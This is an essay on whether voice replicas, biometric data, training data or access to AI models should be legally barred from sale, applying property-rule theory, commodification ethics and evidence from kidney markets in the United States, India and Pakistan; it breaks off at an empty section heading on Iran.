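# Should some AI inputs or capabilities be legally barred from being sold?

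## What it means to bar a sale

A ban on sale forbids people to transfer a thing for payment. It is narrower than an outright prohibition, since it can leave owning the thing, using it and giving it away legal. The usual example is a kidney, which a healthy adult in nearly every country may donate to a patient but may not sell. Many legislatures have passed similar rules for surrogate pregnancy, adoption and, in some places, blood. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have argued for about half a century over when such rules make sense. The debate now extends to artificial intelligence, where people and companies trade in voices, faces, data about the body and the use of powerful software.

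If a government applied the kidney rule unchanged to voice recordings, a person could still read a page aloud and donate the file, as volunteers already do for Common Voice, the Mozilla Foundation's public collection of speech, but an actor could not take a fee for reading the same page. The same rule for iris scans, which are pictures of the coloured ring of the eye that can identify a person, would let a company scan volunteers but not pay them. Brazil's data protection authority imposed roughly this rule on one company in 2025.

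Under the copied rule, the developer of a powerful AI model could still use the model and give it away to the whole world, but couldn't charge for access. If the worry is what strangers might do with the model, this is close to backwards, because a paid service at least gives the developer some idea of who its customers are.

### What changes hands when someone sells an AI input or a model

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by running a training program over a huge number of examples, such as text, photographs or recorded speech, which are called training data. Someone who sells a recording as training data hands over a copy and keeps the original, so she can sell it again, unlike someone who sells a kidney. Economists call data a non-rival good because many people can use it at once without using it up.

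Such a model can produce a digital replica, a realistic computer-made version of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Chris Coons and fifteen colleagues introduced in May 2026, defines the term to include recordings or images in which the person never performed. The definition also covers real performances whose fundamental character someone has materially altered. It excludes ordinary remixing and remastering done with the copyright holder's permission.

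Selling a model can mean two different things. Most leading developers keep the weights private and sell access. The customer sends a request over the internet, the model runs on servers the developer controls, and only the answer comes back. The developer can log what customers do and cut them off. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. These are called open-weight models, and their developers cannot recall the copies.

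### Three ways to protect an entitlement

Most legal writing on this subject starts from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* by Calabresi and Melamed (1972). They observed that the law has to settle who wins when two people's interests conflict, as when one neighbour wants to make noise and the other wants silence. They called the winner's position an entitlement. The state must also decide how to protect the entitlement and whether its holder may trade it away.

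Under a property rule, anyone who wants an entitlement has to buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, applies this rule to voices. The act's text, reproduced in Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), gives every individual a property right in their own voice and defines voice to include simulations. Unless an exception such as parody or news applies, a studio that wants to release a song in a clone of a singer's voice needs her agreement, and she can refuse any offer.

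A liability rule removes that veto. Other people may take or damage the entitlement without asking if they pay an amount that a court or agency sets. Calabresi and Melamed illustrated the appeal with a town that wants a park. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who each privately value their parcel at $8,000, so the site is worth $8 million to them. The town's 100,000 citizens would each pay $100 for the park, or $10 million in total. Everyone could gain from a sale, but each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the $2 million surplus. If enough of them do, the total asking price exceeds $10 million and the sale fails. Compulsory purchase at an official price avoids this problem.

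AI developers who want to train on the work of millions of authors face much the same problem. A legislature could respond with a compulsory licence, which would let a developer copy published work without permission if it pays each author a fee set by a tribunal. Calabresi and Melamed conceded that an owner who says his land is worth $12,000 to him may be telling the truth, perhaps because he is attached to it, and the official price ignores that. A compulsory licence has the same weakness, since an author who would never have agreed to the copying gets the same fee as everyone else.

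Inalienability, the remaining rule, forbids a transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. As introduced, the NO FAKES bill would apply this rule to assignments, which move a right to a new owner, but not to licences, which let someone else use the right while the owner keeps it. A living person could license the right to make digital replicas of her, but an assignment of that right during her lifetime would have no effect. Calabresi and Melamed noted that a rule like this both protects an entitlement and limits what the state has granted in the first place. A right that its holder can't sell is, in one respect, a smaller right, and much of the opposition to bans on sale is based on that objection.

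The same thing can fall under more than one of these rules. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a property rule protects a man's house against a neighbour who would like to buy it, and a liability rule protects it against a government that needs the land for a road. While the man is drunk, the house is inalienable. An inalienability rule can also apply to only one sort of buyer, since by their definition it forbids sale "under some or all circumstances". In another of their examples, a landowner named Taney wants to sell to a polluter named Chase. The sale would hurt Taney's neighbours, but there are too many of them to get together and pay him to refuse. If the pollution would clearly harm the neighbours more than it would benefit Chase, the state does best to bar sales to polluters and leave Taney free to sell to anybody else. Access to a model that is good at finding holes in other people's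 software is like the land, and a gang that extorts money from hospitals is like the polluter.

Porat and Sugarman (2019), in *Limited Inalienability Rules*, proposed a compromise between a property rule and a flat ban. The holder could sell but could later cancel the sale by returning the money, without penalty, and could not waive this right. They applied the idea to surrogate mothers, who in most jurisdictions may recover their costs but may not charge a fee. Under the compromise, a surrogate could charge the market rate and still change her mind up to a legal deadline. Porat and Sugarman expect the parties who hire her to inform her better beforehand and pay her more, since a late change of mind would hurt them most. They admit that those parties may sometimes end up worse off than under either a property rule or a flat ban.

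An actor who had sold a replica of his voice could use such a right to get it back. The right looks weaker for training data, because a developer can delete a recording fairly easily but has no easy way to remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

### Things that people may give but not sell

Some writers call anything that people can't sell "inalienable", while others use the word only for things that people can't transfer in any way. In *Market-Inalienability*, Margaret Jane Radin (1987) used the term "market-inalienable" for things like kidneys, which the holder may not trade in the market but may part with in other ways, such as by gift. Lawmakers sometimes bar sales partly to encourage gifts. Radin also defined commodification, the treatment of something as a good to price and trade, broadly. Her definition covers buying and selling a thing, and also merely talking or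 thinking about it as though it were for sale. Her argument for market-inalienability is a moral one about what market treatment does to things that are part of a person.

Kimberly Krawiec (2009) drew similar boundaries. She set apart things that are illegal altogether and things so closely bound up with membership of a community that the state won't let people give them away or sell them. That leaves things that are neither illegal nor inalienable but that people still can't sell. Heroin would be an example of the first group, a vote of the second and a kidney of the third.

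Roman jurists had a category of things outside commerce, *res extra commercium*, which no private person could own or trade. It included temples, tombs and free people. Legal systems descended from Roman law still use the phrase.

### From free sale to no possession

The law can restrict sales in many ways without banning them. The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out in a 1985 article that a rule can limit who may trade, what they may trade and on what terms. In one of her cases, American homesteaders received public land for free but could not sell their claims until they had lived on the land and farmed it. Lee Anne Fennell built on that work in *Adjusting Alienability* (2009), writing that the power to sell is "not a binary switch to be turned on or off". A legislature can, for instance, cap the price or penalise certain transfers without forbidding them. Porat and Sugarman list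 other options, such as letting people donate organs only to relatives, requiring an official permit, or setting a minimum fee.

The table below lists restrictions from weakest to strictest, with one example of each. All are law somewhere except the time limit on voice licences, which comes from the NO FAKES bill as introduced. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported the bill with an amendment in June 2026.

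| Rule | What the holder may do | A rule of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Free sale | Sell to anyone, permanently | Tennessee lets people sell or license the right to their own voice |
| Sale with consent | Sell something that concerns another person, if that person agrees | Tennessee makes a company liable if it knowingly publishes a person's voice, real or simulated, without authorisation |
| Capped or time-limited sale | Sell, but only up to a set price or for a set period | The NO FAKES bill would limit a living adult's licence to 10 years and a minor's to 5 |
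| Sale to approved buyers only | Sell to some people and not others | Some countries bar the sale of certain cultural property to foreigners |
| Gift but no sale | Give away, keep or use | The United States lets people donate a kidney and forbids them to sell one |
| No transfer at all | Keep or use | A voter may neither sell her vote nor give it away |
| No possession | Nothing | US federal law makes it a crime to hold the smallpox virus without government authority |

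The top row carries more risk than it appears to. Tennessee's code, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Property right in use of name, photograph, likeness*, makes the right in a person's voice "freely assignable and licensable". Jennifer Rothman warned in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk* that this could leave living people with no rights in their own names, likenesses and voices, because somebody else would own them. This might happen to a young singer who signs a bad contract. The NO FAKES bill guards against this by allowing licences but not assignments, and it adds terms of the sort Rose-Ackerman had in mind. A licence must be in writing and signed, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and a court must also approve it if the person is a minor.

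The order of the rows is also only a rough guide to strictness. It reflects how freely the holder can make money, not how widely the thing spreads. A gift-only rule would let an AI developer publish its model's weights to everyone, while the approved-buyers rule, which the table ranks as milder, might limit the same model to twenty banks.

### Who is selling

Tennessee's statute falls in three places on this scale, depending on who is supplying what. A singer may freely sell the right to her own voice. A company that holds recordings of her needs her authorisation to publish an imitation. If the primary purpose of a piece of software is to produce the voice or likeness of one particular, identifiable individual, anyone who makes it available knowing that the individual has not authorised this is liable, even if the download is free.

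That difference probably matters more than the difference between a voice and an iris. Sometimes the seller is the person concerned, and a ban takes an option away from the person it is supposed to protect. She may reasonably object that she knew what she was doing and needed the money. Sometimes the seller is a company holding data about her, such as a data broker, which collects and sells information about people it has no direct dealings with. She is not a party to that sale and may never learn of it. A ban costs her no income, and a consent rule would at least give her a say in the sale. Sometimes the seller is the maker of a model. The people who could be harmed if a customer misuses it are mostly strangers to both buyer and seller, like Taney's neighbours, and no developer could get consent from all of them.

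A woman might sell a scan of her eye to a company for a few dollars. The company sells it to a broker, and a developer buys it from the broker, uses it to train a recognition system and sells access to that system. Barring any one of these sales leaves the others legal, though it may still affect them. Fennell was mainly interested in how limits on resale change the earlier decision to acquire something, as when people buy up concert tickets or internet addresses only to resell them. If the company could not resell the scan, it would have less reason to buy it from the woman, and perhaps none.

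## Stating the reason for a ban

A government that wants to ban a sale has to explain what is wrong with the payment. If the problem is where the thing ends up, giving it away does the same damage, and a ban on sales leaves that legal. One way to check a proposed ban is to ask whether the objection would still hold if the holder gave the thing away.

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski base their position on this check. Their 2016 book *Markets without Limits* defends the claim that whatever people may do unpaid, they may also do for pay. Koplin (2018), who criticises the thesis, states it more exactly: people may buy and sell anything that they may permissibly possess and exchange outside a market. Brennan and Jaworski accept that nobody may sell images of child abuse, because nobody may have them, whether or not anyone pays. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame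 Philosophical Reviews, they also think it reasonable to regulate a market to protect third parties, prevent unjust exploitation or get a better distribution. But they deny that payment alone can make an innocent transfer wrong, so a defender of a gift-only rule has to find a case where it does.

### Harm that a gift would also cause

Harm to third parties isn't a reason to ban only the sale of something. An extortion gang can do as much damage to a hospital with free software as with software it paid for. The same goes for some personal data, since a woman who shares her DNA reveals something about her brother whether or not anyone pays her.

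Payment can still affect how much harm occurs. Most poachers wouldn't shoot elephants without pay, so a ban on selling ivory protects elephants, even though the objection is to the killing. A ban on selling access to AI models could backfire, since a developer who can't charge may publish the weights instead. So harm to third parties mainly supports a rule about who may receive something, whether or not they pay for it. It supports a ban on sale only where profit is the reason the thing is made or distributed.

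### Things that are part of a person

Radin's argument does pass the check, because she thought that giving and selling do opposite things to the giver. She divided property into two kinds. Property is fungible if money can replace it without loss to the owner, and personal, like a home, if the owner identifies with it so closely that money can't replace it. She considered bodily integrity, sexuality, work and political commitments even closer to the self, as attributes that nobody should think of as detachable objects.

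On her account, treating such things as fungible does harm in two ways. Workers who come to see their labour as a commodity cut their daily life off from their idea of who they are. Workers who don't see it that way feel estranged from the people who do, because those people don't see them as whole persons. A gift of something personal, by contrast, expresses or starts a relationship with the person who receives it.

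A voice looks like a good candidate for personal property, and a face an even better one. But Radin's view left room for selling personal things, and a total ban would be hard to defend when people sell their homes and their work all the time. She also did not think strong attachment was enough to make something justifiably personal. A robber baron may identify deeply with his business empire, and she judged that attachment a bad one. She offered no formula for telling which things are justifiably personal and relied on a moral judgement in each case, so a critic can fairly complain that her approach gives legislators little guidance.

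She therefore needed a further reason to stop someone who wants to sell, and she considered three. She rejected one, that commodification is bad in itself, because it would condemn selling nuts and bolts along with selling love. Another, which she called the prophylactic argument, applies to trades that almost nobody would make freely, such as selling oneself into slavery. If the sale is itself good evidence of coercion, a flat ban may be the most reliable protection. The political philosopher Michael Walzer had called such trades "desperate exchanges", a phrase Radin returned to in *From Babyselling to Boilerplate*.

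Her remaining argument, the domino theory, was that for some things a paid version drives out the unpaid one. Once blood has a market price, a donor who used to give a stranger life or health is giving the equivalent of fifty dollars, and may stop donating. Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher, had claimed in 1970 that paying for blood had this effect. Radin found the theory convincing for babies. If a baby industry existed, she asked, how could parents avoid putting a dollar value on their children, or children on themselves? She was more doubtful that the theory holds generally, because people still value homes and jobs for reasons other than money. Whether it holds for a particular good is a factual question, so a ban that relies on it needs evidence.

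Radin herself raised the most damaging objection to the prophylactic argument. If poverty coerces a woman into selling, a ban doesn't make her less poor. It takes away an income and leaves her with choices she thinks are worse. But allowing the sale may entrench the inequality that made her want to sell. Radin called this the double bind. She concluded that justice requires redistributing wealth and power, and that in the meantime lawmakers have to decide case by case.

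She would ban baby-selling outright and, provisionally, paid surrogacy. For prostitution she proposed "incomplete commodification", under which selling sex is legal but pimping, recruitment and probably advertising are not. An equivalent rule for voice replicas would let actors license their own but forbid companies to trade in other people's.

### What a price expresses

Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways. They love a child, respect a colleague, admire a painting and merely use a hammer. Under market norms, buyer and seller can be strangers, each looks after their own interests, and a dissatisfied party walks away rather than arguing. Anderson thought these norms suit things that people merely use, but not things that deserve love or respect. Her main example was commercial surrogacy, where the contract requires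 a woman to suppress the love that pregnancy normally encourages.

Michael Sandel made a related argument in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), that buying and selling some goods degrades them. He called this corruption, and noted that it would remain a problem even in a society without unjust inequalities, where worries about fairness to poor sellers would disappear. One of his examples is a wedding toast bought from a website. The best man may deliver it well and the guests may cry, but the couple would think less of it if they knew he had bought it. A bought kidney works as well as a donated one, so the corruption argument against selling kidneys has to be about something other than the kidney. Sandel suggested that the trade encourages people to see a human being as a collection of spare parts.

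Brennan and Jaworski (2015), in *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, call such complaints semiotic objections because they condemn a sale for what it communicates. They reply that the meaning of money is a social convention that varies from place to place and can be bad. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea once showed respect for their dead by eating them, which spread kuru, a fatal brain disease. Once they knew this, respect for the dead gave them no good reason to continue. Brennan and Jaworski conclude that if a taboo on selling kidneys lets patients die, people should revise the taboo.

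This reply is strong where a ban leads to deaths, but somewhat weaker for voices and faces, where a ban mostly reduces income.

Several philosophers have tried to rescue the argument. In *Expressive Objections to Markets*, Layman (2016) granted that the symbolism varies between cultures and matters less than the benefits of trade. He denied that this defeats the objection, because he thinks its basis is normative, not symbolic. A man who sells his friend's secrets, for instance, has failed as a friend whatever money symbolises in his culture. More modestly, *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* (*Public Affairs Quarterly*) argues that the most compelling versions tie the message to a separate wrong that it causes or forms part of, and that critics of markets have mostly argued this way all along. A legislator probably does best to name that separate wrong, because someone who doesn't already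 feel that a price insults the human voice is unlikely to accept a ban for that reason alone.

### Satz's four tests

Debra Satz focused less on the nature of the good and more on the situation of the people trading. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), she called a market noxious if it does badly on four criteria, two about the parties and two about the results. *Roth and Satz on repugnant/noxious markets*, a 2012 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, sets out the criteria.

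Weak agency means that one side knows far less than the other or isn't making the decision, as when parents send a child to work. Vulnerability means that one party is in such need, or so much weaker than the other, that it has to accept almost any terms. Harm to individuals covers both the parties and outsiders, for example when the proceeds of a trade fund a civil war. Satz used harm to society narrowly, for markets that destroy the conditions people need to deal with each other as equals, "without having to beg or to push others around".

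A very high score on one of Satz's tests can be enough to make a market noxious. *Satz' Account of Noxious Markets* (2013) points out that she offered the tests as rough guidelines, not strict conditions. An obvious objection is that they cover too many markets, since many tenants, borrowers and job-seekers are badly informed or desperate. Two people who apply the tests honestly may also reach different conclusions.

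Satz would agree that they can't settle a case mechanically. Their main use is probably in choosing a remedy.

If sellers know too little, the law can require plain terms or, as Porat and Sugarman proposed, give sellers a right to cancel. If they are desperate, a minimum price or better welfare payments may help them more than a ban. But no contract term repairs harm to equal standing, so a market in votes would be unacceptable even with fair prices and full disclosure.

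Weak agency also remains a problem when we apply the check at the start of this section, because someone who gives an app her face for free, under terms she hasn't read, knows no more about how it will be used than someone who sells hers.

### The best-option argument

The most common defence of kidney sales starts from the seller's own judgement. *Imposing options on people in poverty* (Rippon 2014) sets out the argument before attacking it. A poor person who would sell a kidney must think every other option worse, so a ban takes away her best option and leaves her worse off in her own view. Overruling her for her own good would be paternalistic. The philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards and her colleagues compared a ban to ending slum housing by bulldozing the slums.

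Rippon disputed the middle step, arguing that having an option can hurt a person even if she would choose well. A cashier at a rural filling station, for example, is safer without a key to the safe, because a robber has no reason to threaten someone who can't open it. Similarly, a poor person might be worst off if she could sell a kidney but refused, better off if she sold it, and best off if nobody could sell. She would then gain from selling in a legal market and still have good reason to vote against creating one.

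The harm comes from other people's expectations. At present no landlord can blame a tenant for keeping both kidneys. If sales became normal, landlords, relatives and benefits offices could ask why she hadn't sold one. Satz had already made a similar point about credit. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, she expected lenders to demand kidneys as collateral, and held that nobody should be worse off for refusing to sell a body part. In *The Moral Limits of Markets* (2008), she called this effect on unwilling people the strongest argument against kidney markets. Rippon also cited the anthropologist Lawrence Cohen, whose fieldwork in Chennai, India, suggested that moneylenders might press debtors harder in districts where many people had sold a kidney.

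Almost any market creates some pressure to sell, so Rippon had to explain why kidneys are special. He pointed to the importance of controlling intrusions into one's body and to the risk of the operation, which kills about 1 donor in 3,000.

Thaysen and Sønderholm replied in *Organ Markets, Options, and an Over-Inclusiveness Objection* (2024) that the same reasoning would condemn ordinary dangerous jobs. American crop workers had roughly a 1 in 4,800 chance of dying at work in 2020, so two years in the fields are riskier than giving up a kidney. If Rippon is right, they argue, the United States does poor Mexicans a favour by keeping them out of those jobs, because nobody can then pressure them to go. They agree that new options bring new pressure, but they blame means-testing, which makes people use up their assets before they can get public help.

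In *The best argument against kidney sales fails*, Semrau (2014) distinguished pressure to sell a kidney from pressure to find money when a kidney is one thing a person could sell. A ban relieves only the first kind, because a debtor who needs cash still needs it and has one fewer way to get it. Semrau also expected little pressure of any kind in a well-run market. If a single public agency paid about $100,000 per kidney and bought only from local residents, American demand of around 35,000 a year would mean roughly 1 seller for every 9,000 people. Many volunteers would be turned down, so a relative or lender couldn't count on the money and would have little reason to push someone to sell.

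Koplin (2017), in *Can Options Make Us Worse Off*, defended Rippon with reports from existing kidney markets. Sellers in Iran, where the trade is legal, and on black markets elsewhere have described pressure from moneylenders and husbands. Koplin compared the option to sell to duelling. Men accepted duels because refusing would have ruined their reputations, and a ban let them refuse without shame. Semrau replied, in *Understanding choice, pressure and markets in kidneys*, that Koplin had misunderstood Semrau's distinction and was too pessimistic about regulation. *Simon Rippon claims having a market for organs might harm society*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that having something to sell also helps people borrow, for instance to buy a car that gets them to a better job.

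Neither side's argument fully applies to data. Semrau relies on kidney sales being rare, whereas a company that trains face-recognition systems might want to buy from millions of people. Rippon relies on surgery and a risk of death, and a face scan involves neither. But the structure of his argument still applies. If some actors agree to sell replicas of themselves, a studio can insist that all of them do, and an actor who would rather not is worse off even though nobody forced her. A legislature could partly address this by forbidding employers to demand replicas and benefits offices to count them as assets, but pressure from relatives would be harder to prevent.

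### Why public disgust isn't enough

In a 2007 article, the economist Alvin Roth used the word "repugnant" for trades that willing parties want to make and other people want to stop. He treated the objection as a real constraint on markets, much like a technical limit. In 1998, for example, Californians voted to ban the sale of horse meat for people to eat, although eating it would not have harmed other diners.

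Views about which trades are repugnant change over time. Many societies once condemned lending at interest and now accept it. Indentured servitude, in which migrants to America were bound to work for years in exchange for their passage, was once ordinary and is now illegal. Since people have been disgusted by harmless trades and have accepted terrible ones, their disgust can't justify a ban. But legislators can take it as a sign that the trade may cause harm worth looking for, or that people will resist a law permitting it.

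In *Taboo and Technology* (2024), Nielsen measured this kind of reaction to sales of personal data. She took her method from earlier research on taboo trades, in which people either refuse to name a price or name one well above the market rate. In her first experiment, 741 American adults read about John, who runs a website for trading car parts. A firm offers to buy either his users' personal data or some unused paper, at a usual price of $5 or $25 per unit. Participants could suggest a price for John or answer that he should not sell.

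| Item for sale | Refused to price it when the usual price was $5 | Refused when it was $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' personal data | 42.5% | 37.0% |
| Unused paper | 7.9% | 8.1% |

The higher price had no detectable effect on refusals. Letting participants share John's proceeds with his users didn't reduce refusals either. Participants who did name a price tended to name one above the usual price for data, but not for paper.

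The second experiment, with 716 adults, varied the seller and the payment. John was either the website's owner, selling data about others, or a user, selling his own. The firm offered $5, $25, one film-rental voucher or five. In every version, more than 40% of participants told John to refuse, and they were more likely to do so when the data were his own. This is evidence against the expectation that people object less when the person the data describe is paid.

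Nielsen reads these results as a taboo on selling data. She considered whether participants were only advising John to avoid risks such as identity theft, but thought this couldn't explain refusals on behalf of both owner and user. It may explain more than she allows. Neither experiment included a version in which John gave the data away, so we can't tell how many participants objected to the payment and how many objected to the data leaving the site at all. Participants who used the words "sale" or "sell" in their explanations were more likely to refuse, which is some evidence that payment mattered. But around 60% of people in the first experiment were willing to price the data.

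Nielsen did not conclude that governments should ban the sales. She warned that the taboo may have led American states to focus on data sales, which are fairly rare, and to neglect companies that share data for free or make money from algorithms built on it.

### Matching the reason to the rule

The table sets each reason beside the rule that it best supports, using the scale of restrictions from the previous section.

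| Reason for restricting the sale | Does it also count against a gift? | Rule it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The thing is dangerous in the wrong hands | Yes | Approved recipients only, whether or not they pay; no possession in the worst cases |
| The thing is part of the person, and selling would spoil giving | No | Gift but no sale |
| The thing is part of the person, but selling and giving can coexist | No | Sale by the person herself, with limits on brokers and advertising |
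| A price expresses the wrong attitude | No | Gift but no sale, if the sale also does some separate wrong |
| Sellers don't understand what they are agreeing to | Yes | Specific terms, time limits and a right to cancel |
| Sellers are desperate | Seldom | Minimum price or income support; a ban if these fail and sellers end up worse off |
| The trade destroys people's standing as equals | Usually | No transfer at all, as with votes |
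| The option exposes unwilling people to pressure | Sometimes, as when relatives press for a donation | No demands from employers, lenders or benefits offices; gift but no sale if the pressure continues |
| Outsiders find the trade repugnant | It varies | None, until someone identifies a harm |

Suppose a software company offers an audiobook narrator $3,000 for twenty hours of recordings and the permanent right to generate speech in her voice for any purpose. The deal does badly on Satz's test of agency because the narrator can't foresee what the company, or whoever buys it, will do with the replica in fifteen years, and because the company wrote the contract.

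A narrator's vulnerability depends on facts that won't be in the contract. She can bargain or walk away if she has steady work and other offers, but not if she is behind on the rent or if publishers hire only narrators who have signed.

The sale could seriously harm individuals. The narrator may lose jobs to the replica, or it may be used to read out material she finds hateful. A fraudster could use it to phone her parents, but he could also clone her voice from a free podcast, so banning the sale would do little to stop him. Other narrators may also lose work, but ordinary competition has that effect too, and Satz's test is about much graver outcomes.

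A single sale seems to do little harm to society, in Satz's sense. The harm would grow if low-paid workers commonly had to leave a replica behind as a condition of being hired.

These scores support allowing the sale with regulation. The narrator should be able to license particular uses of her voice for a limited time and withdraw later, and publishers should not be able to require a replica as a condition of work. Two changes to the facts would alter this conclusion. If the contract transferred the whole right, so that she needed the company's permission to license her own voice, better information would not cure the harm, and a ban on such transfers would be justified. If the narrator were nine years old and her father signed for her, the sale would fail the agency test however clear the terms were.

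## What bans on selling kidneys have done

Rippon and Semrau disagreed partly about facts, such as how hard lenders and relatives would press poor people to sell and how many willing sellers a government could find. There is some evidence on both points because governments have treated kidney sales differently. The United States has banned them since 1984, while Iran has run a legal market since 1988. Pakistan first outlawed the trade in 2007. In 2008 Israel stopped its insurers from paying for illegally traded kidneys abroad.

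### The American ban and its exceptions

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 bans the sale of kidneys for transplant in the United States. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition of organ purchases* (2023) makes it a crime to knowingly acquire, receive or transfer a human organ "for valuable consideration for use in human transplantation". Buyers, sellers and brokers all risk a fine of up to $50,000 and up to five years in prison.

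Most spending on transplantation remains legal. Surgeons, hospitals and the organisations that test, store and transport organs may charge reasonable fees. Donors may recover lost wages and the cost of travel and housing, but they may not make a profit.

In 2007 Congress added another exception, for paired kidney donation. Suppose a man wants to give his wife a kidney but his blood type doesn't suit her, and a second couple has the same problem. If each man's kidney suits the other's wife, the couples can swap. Each man gives up a kidney on condition that his own wife gets one, which looks a lot like payment in kind. The Justice Department's *Legality of Alternative Organ Donation Practices Under 42 U.S.C. § 274e* had already concluded that such swaps don't break the ban, and that a donor may also give to a stranger so that his relative moves up the waiting list. The Congressional Research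 Service's *Living Organ Donation and Valuable Consideration* explains that "valuable consideration" in the statute means "money or the equivalent", so Americans may barter kidneys under strict conditions but not sell them for cash.

### How short of kidneys the United States is

American surgeons transplanted 27,573 kidneys in 2025, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026). Of these, 21,052 came from deceased donors and 6,521 from living donors. The number of deceased kidney donors fell from 15,937 to 15,274 that year, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026), while living donation rose slightly.

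The American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure* (2026) puts the kidney waiting list at 97,059 people. SRTR, the federal registry of transplant recipients, counted a record 49,249 adults joining the list in 2024, over 20,000 more than the number of kidneys transplanted in a year. Many people leave the list without a transplant, so it doesn't grow by that amount. In 2014, for example, 4,761 patients died waiting and another 3,668 became too ill for the operation.

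These figures show how many kidneys are missing, but not how many of them a payment would bring in.

### What sellers in India and Pakistan reported

The best-known survey of sellers comes from the Indian city of Chennai, where Madhav Goyal and colleagues interviewed 305 people who had sold a kidney, on average about six years earlier. *Selling a Kidney to Escape Desperate Poverty Does Not Succeed* (2002) summarises their results, which appeared in a medical journal that year. Of the sellers, 96% had sold to pay off debts. Buyers had promised them about $1,410 on average but paid about $1,070. Roughly three quarters were still in debt, and average family income had fallen by about a third, from $660 to $420 a year. Most reported worse health, and 79% would advise others against selling.

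The operation may not have caused the fall in income, because a family that sells a kidney to pay a moneylender is probably getting poorer already. Goyal's team had no comparison group of equally indebted families who kept their kidneys, and it relied on sellers to remember what they had earned years before.

For *A socioeconomic survey of kidney vendors in Pakistan* (2007), Naqvi, Ali and colleagues interviewed 239 kidney sellers around Sargodha. Two thirds were bonded labourers, who work for a landlord to pay off a debt, in some cases one inherited from their fathers or grandfathers. The agreed price averaged $1,737, but no seller received the full amount. After deductions for the surgery, hospital stay and travel, they were paid $1,377 on average, more than seven years' earnings at the average reported income of $15 a month.

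The payment was also slightly more than the sellers' average debt of $1,311, yet only 10 of the 239 said they had repaid their debts. Some had spent part of the money on houses, weddings or small businesses. Others didn't know how much they owed, because the landlord had given them nothing in writing. About 85% saw no economic improvement, and only three people said their health was as good as before.

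Even so, 35% said they would encourage a relative to sell, including nearly half of the bonded labourers. Naqvi and colleagues attributed this to desperation to free another son or daughter from bondage. The best-option argument also predicts this, since these people knew how badly a sale could go and still thought it better than the alternatives.

The same survey has some of the few numbers on the pressure that worried Rippon. Twelve sellers, or 5%, said a landlord had coerced them, and 57 said their families had motivated them. Staff from transplant centres had recruited 88 sellers.

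A smaller study in the same district found less encouraging signs of how sellers feel afterwards. For *Conversations with Kidney Vendors in Pakistan* (2009), Moazam, Zaman and Jafarey interviewed 32 sellers at length in 2007. Buyers had promised 160,000 rupees on average but paid 103,000, less than the sellers' average debt of 130,000. Only one of the sellers asked directly would recommend selling a kidney to anyone else. A psychologist screened 20 of them for anxiety and depression and referred ten to a psychiatrist. None went. Those the team's local contact could reach were either unwilling to go or afraid to ask the landlord for a day off.

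The Pakistani figures are best treated as rough. Moazam and colleagues put local wages at $50 to $60 a month, several times what Naqvi's sellers reported. Naqvi's team travelled with a television crew filming a documentary about kidney sales, and interviewed people who came forward. Both teams included staff of the Sindh Institute of Urology and Transplantation, a Karachi hospital that accepts only relatives as donors and campaigned for a ban. But the Chennai team had no such connection and heard similar accounts. A later review of qualitative research, *Why do people sell their kidneys?*, also found that sellers in the Indian subcontinent had failed to escape their debts.

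### What carries over to a regulated market

Supporters of legal payment reply that these surveys describe bad markets. No court would have helped a Sargodha labourer recover the missing $360, and nobody checked whether he was healthy enough to sell a kidney. *Pakistan Abolishes Kidney Market and Ushers in a New Era* (Rizvi, Naqvi and colleagues, 2010) reports that when the Karachi hospital later examined sellers, 27% had hepatitis C and a third had kidney function low enough to put them at high risk of chronic kidney disease. Careful screening would have turned many of them away. It would also have protected buyers, who, according to *Ending the organ trade*, tend to do worse than other transplant patients.

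This reply is convincing on underpayment, screening and aftercare, but less so on debt. If clinics had paid in full, the average seller would have had about $430 left after clearing the average debt, but he would still have earned too little to get through an illness or a wedding without borrowing again. In a regulated market in Punjab, the same bonded labourers would have sold their kidneys.

Bans don't explain all the abuses in the kidney trade. Some defenders of sales blame bans for pushing the trade into the hands of criminals, which may be what happened in Chennai, where many of the sales probably took place after India outlawed the trade in 1994. But Pakistan had not yet banned kidney sales in 2006, and sellers in Sargodha suffered from a lack of rules and from their landlords' power over them.

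### What happened when Pakistan banned the trade

India's ban seems to have moved part of the trade to Pakistan. Rizvi and colleagues list the ban among the reasons Pakistan became the largest centre of transplant tourism by 2005. Foreigners paid $20,000 to $30,000 for a package, of which sellers got $1,000 to $2,000.

Pakistan banned kidney sales in late 2007, with prison sentences of up to ten years. Donors had to be relatives or have a committee's approval. Rizvi and colleagues estimate that Pakistani hospitals did about 2,500 kidney transplants a year before the ban. Of these, 1,500 went to foreigners with bought kidneys, 500 to Pakistanis with bought kidneys, and 500 to Pakistanis with a relative's kidney. In 2009 the new regulator counted 871 kidney transplants in total.

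If these numbers are right, the ban ended most of the transplants for foreigners. Pakistani patients received slightly fewer kidneys than before, but far more of the kidneys came from relatives. Rizvi and colleagues say that local patients gained over 1,000 transplants by the end of 2008, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The rise in family donation is consistent with the idea that relatives had felt less need to donate when patients could buy kidneys cheaply. But the Karachi hospital did 544 of the 871 operations, free of charge, and had tripled its dialysis capacity since 2005. Free treatment may explain as much of the rise as the ban does.

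Rizvi and colleagues, who had campaigned for the law, also report that illegal operations fell to negligible numbers. But Hasnain (2012), in *Understanding Socioeconomic Characteristics of Kidney Sellers in Pakistan*, interviewed sellers after the ban and concluded that the trade was continuing through the same channels. Both accounts could be partly true, since a trade can shrink a great deal and still be easy for a desperate person to find.

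### Iran's legal market

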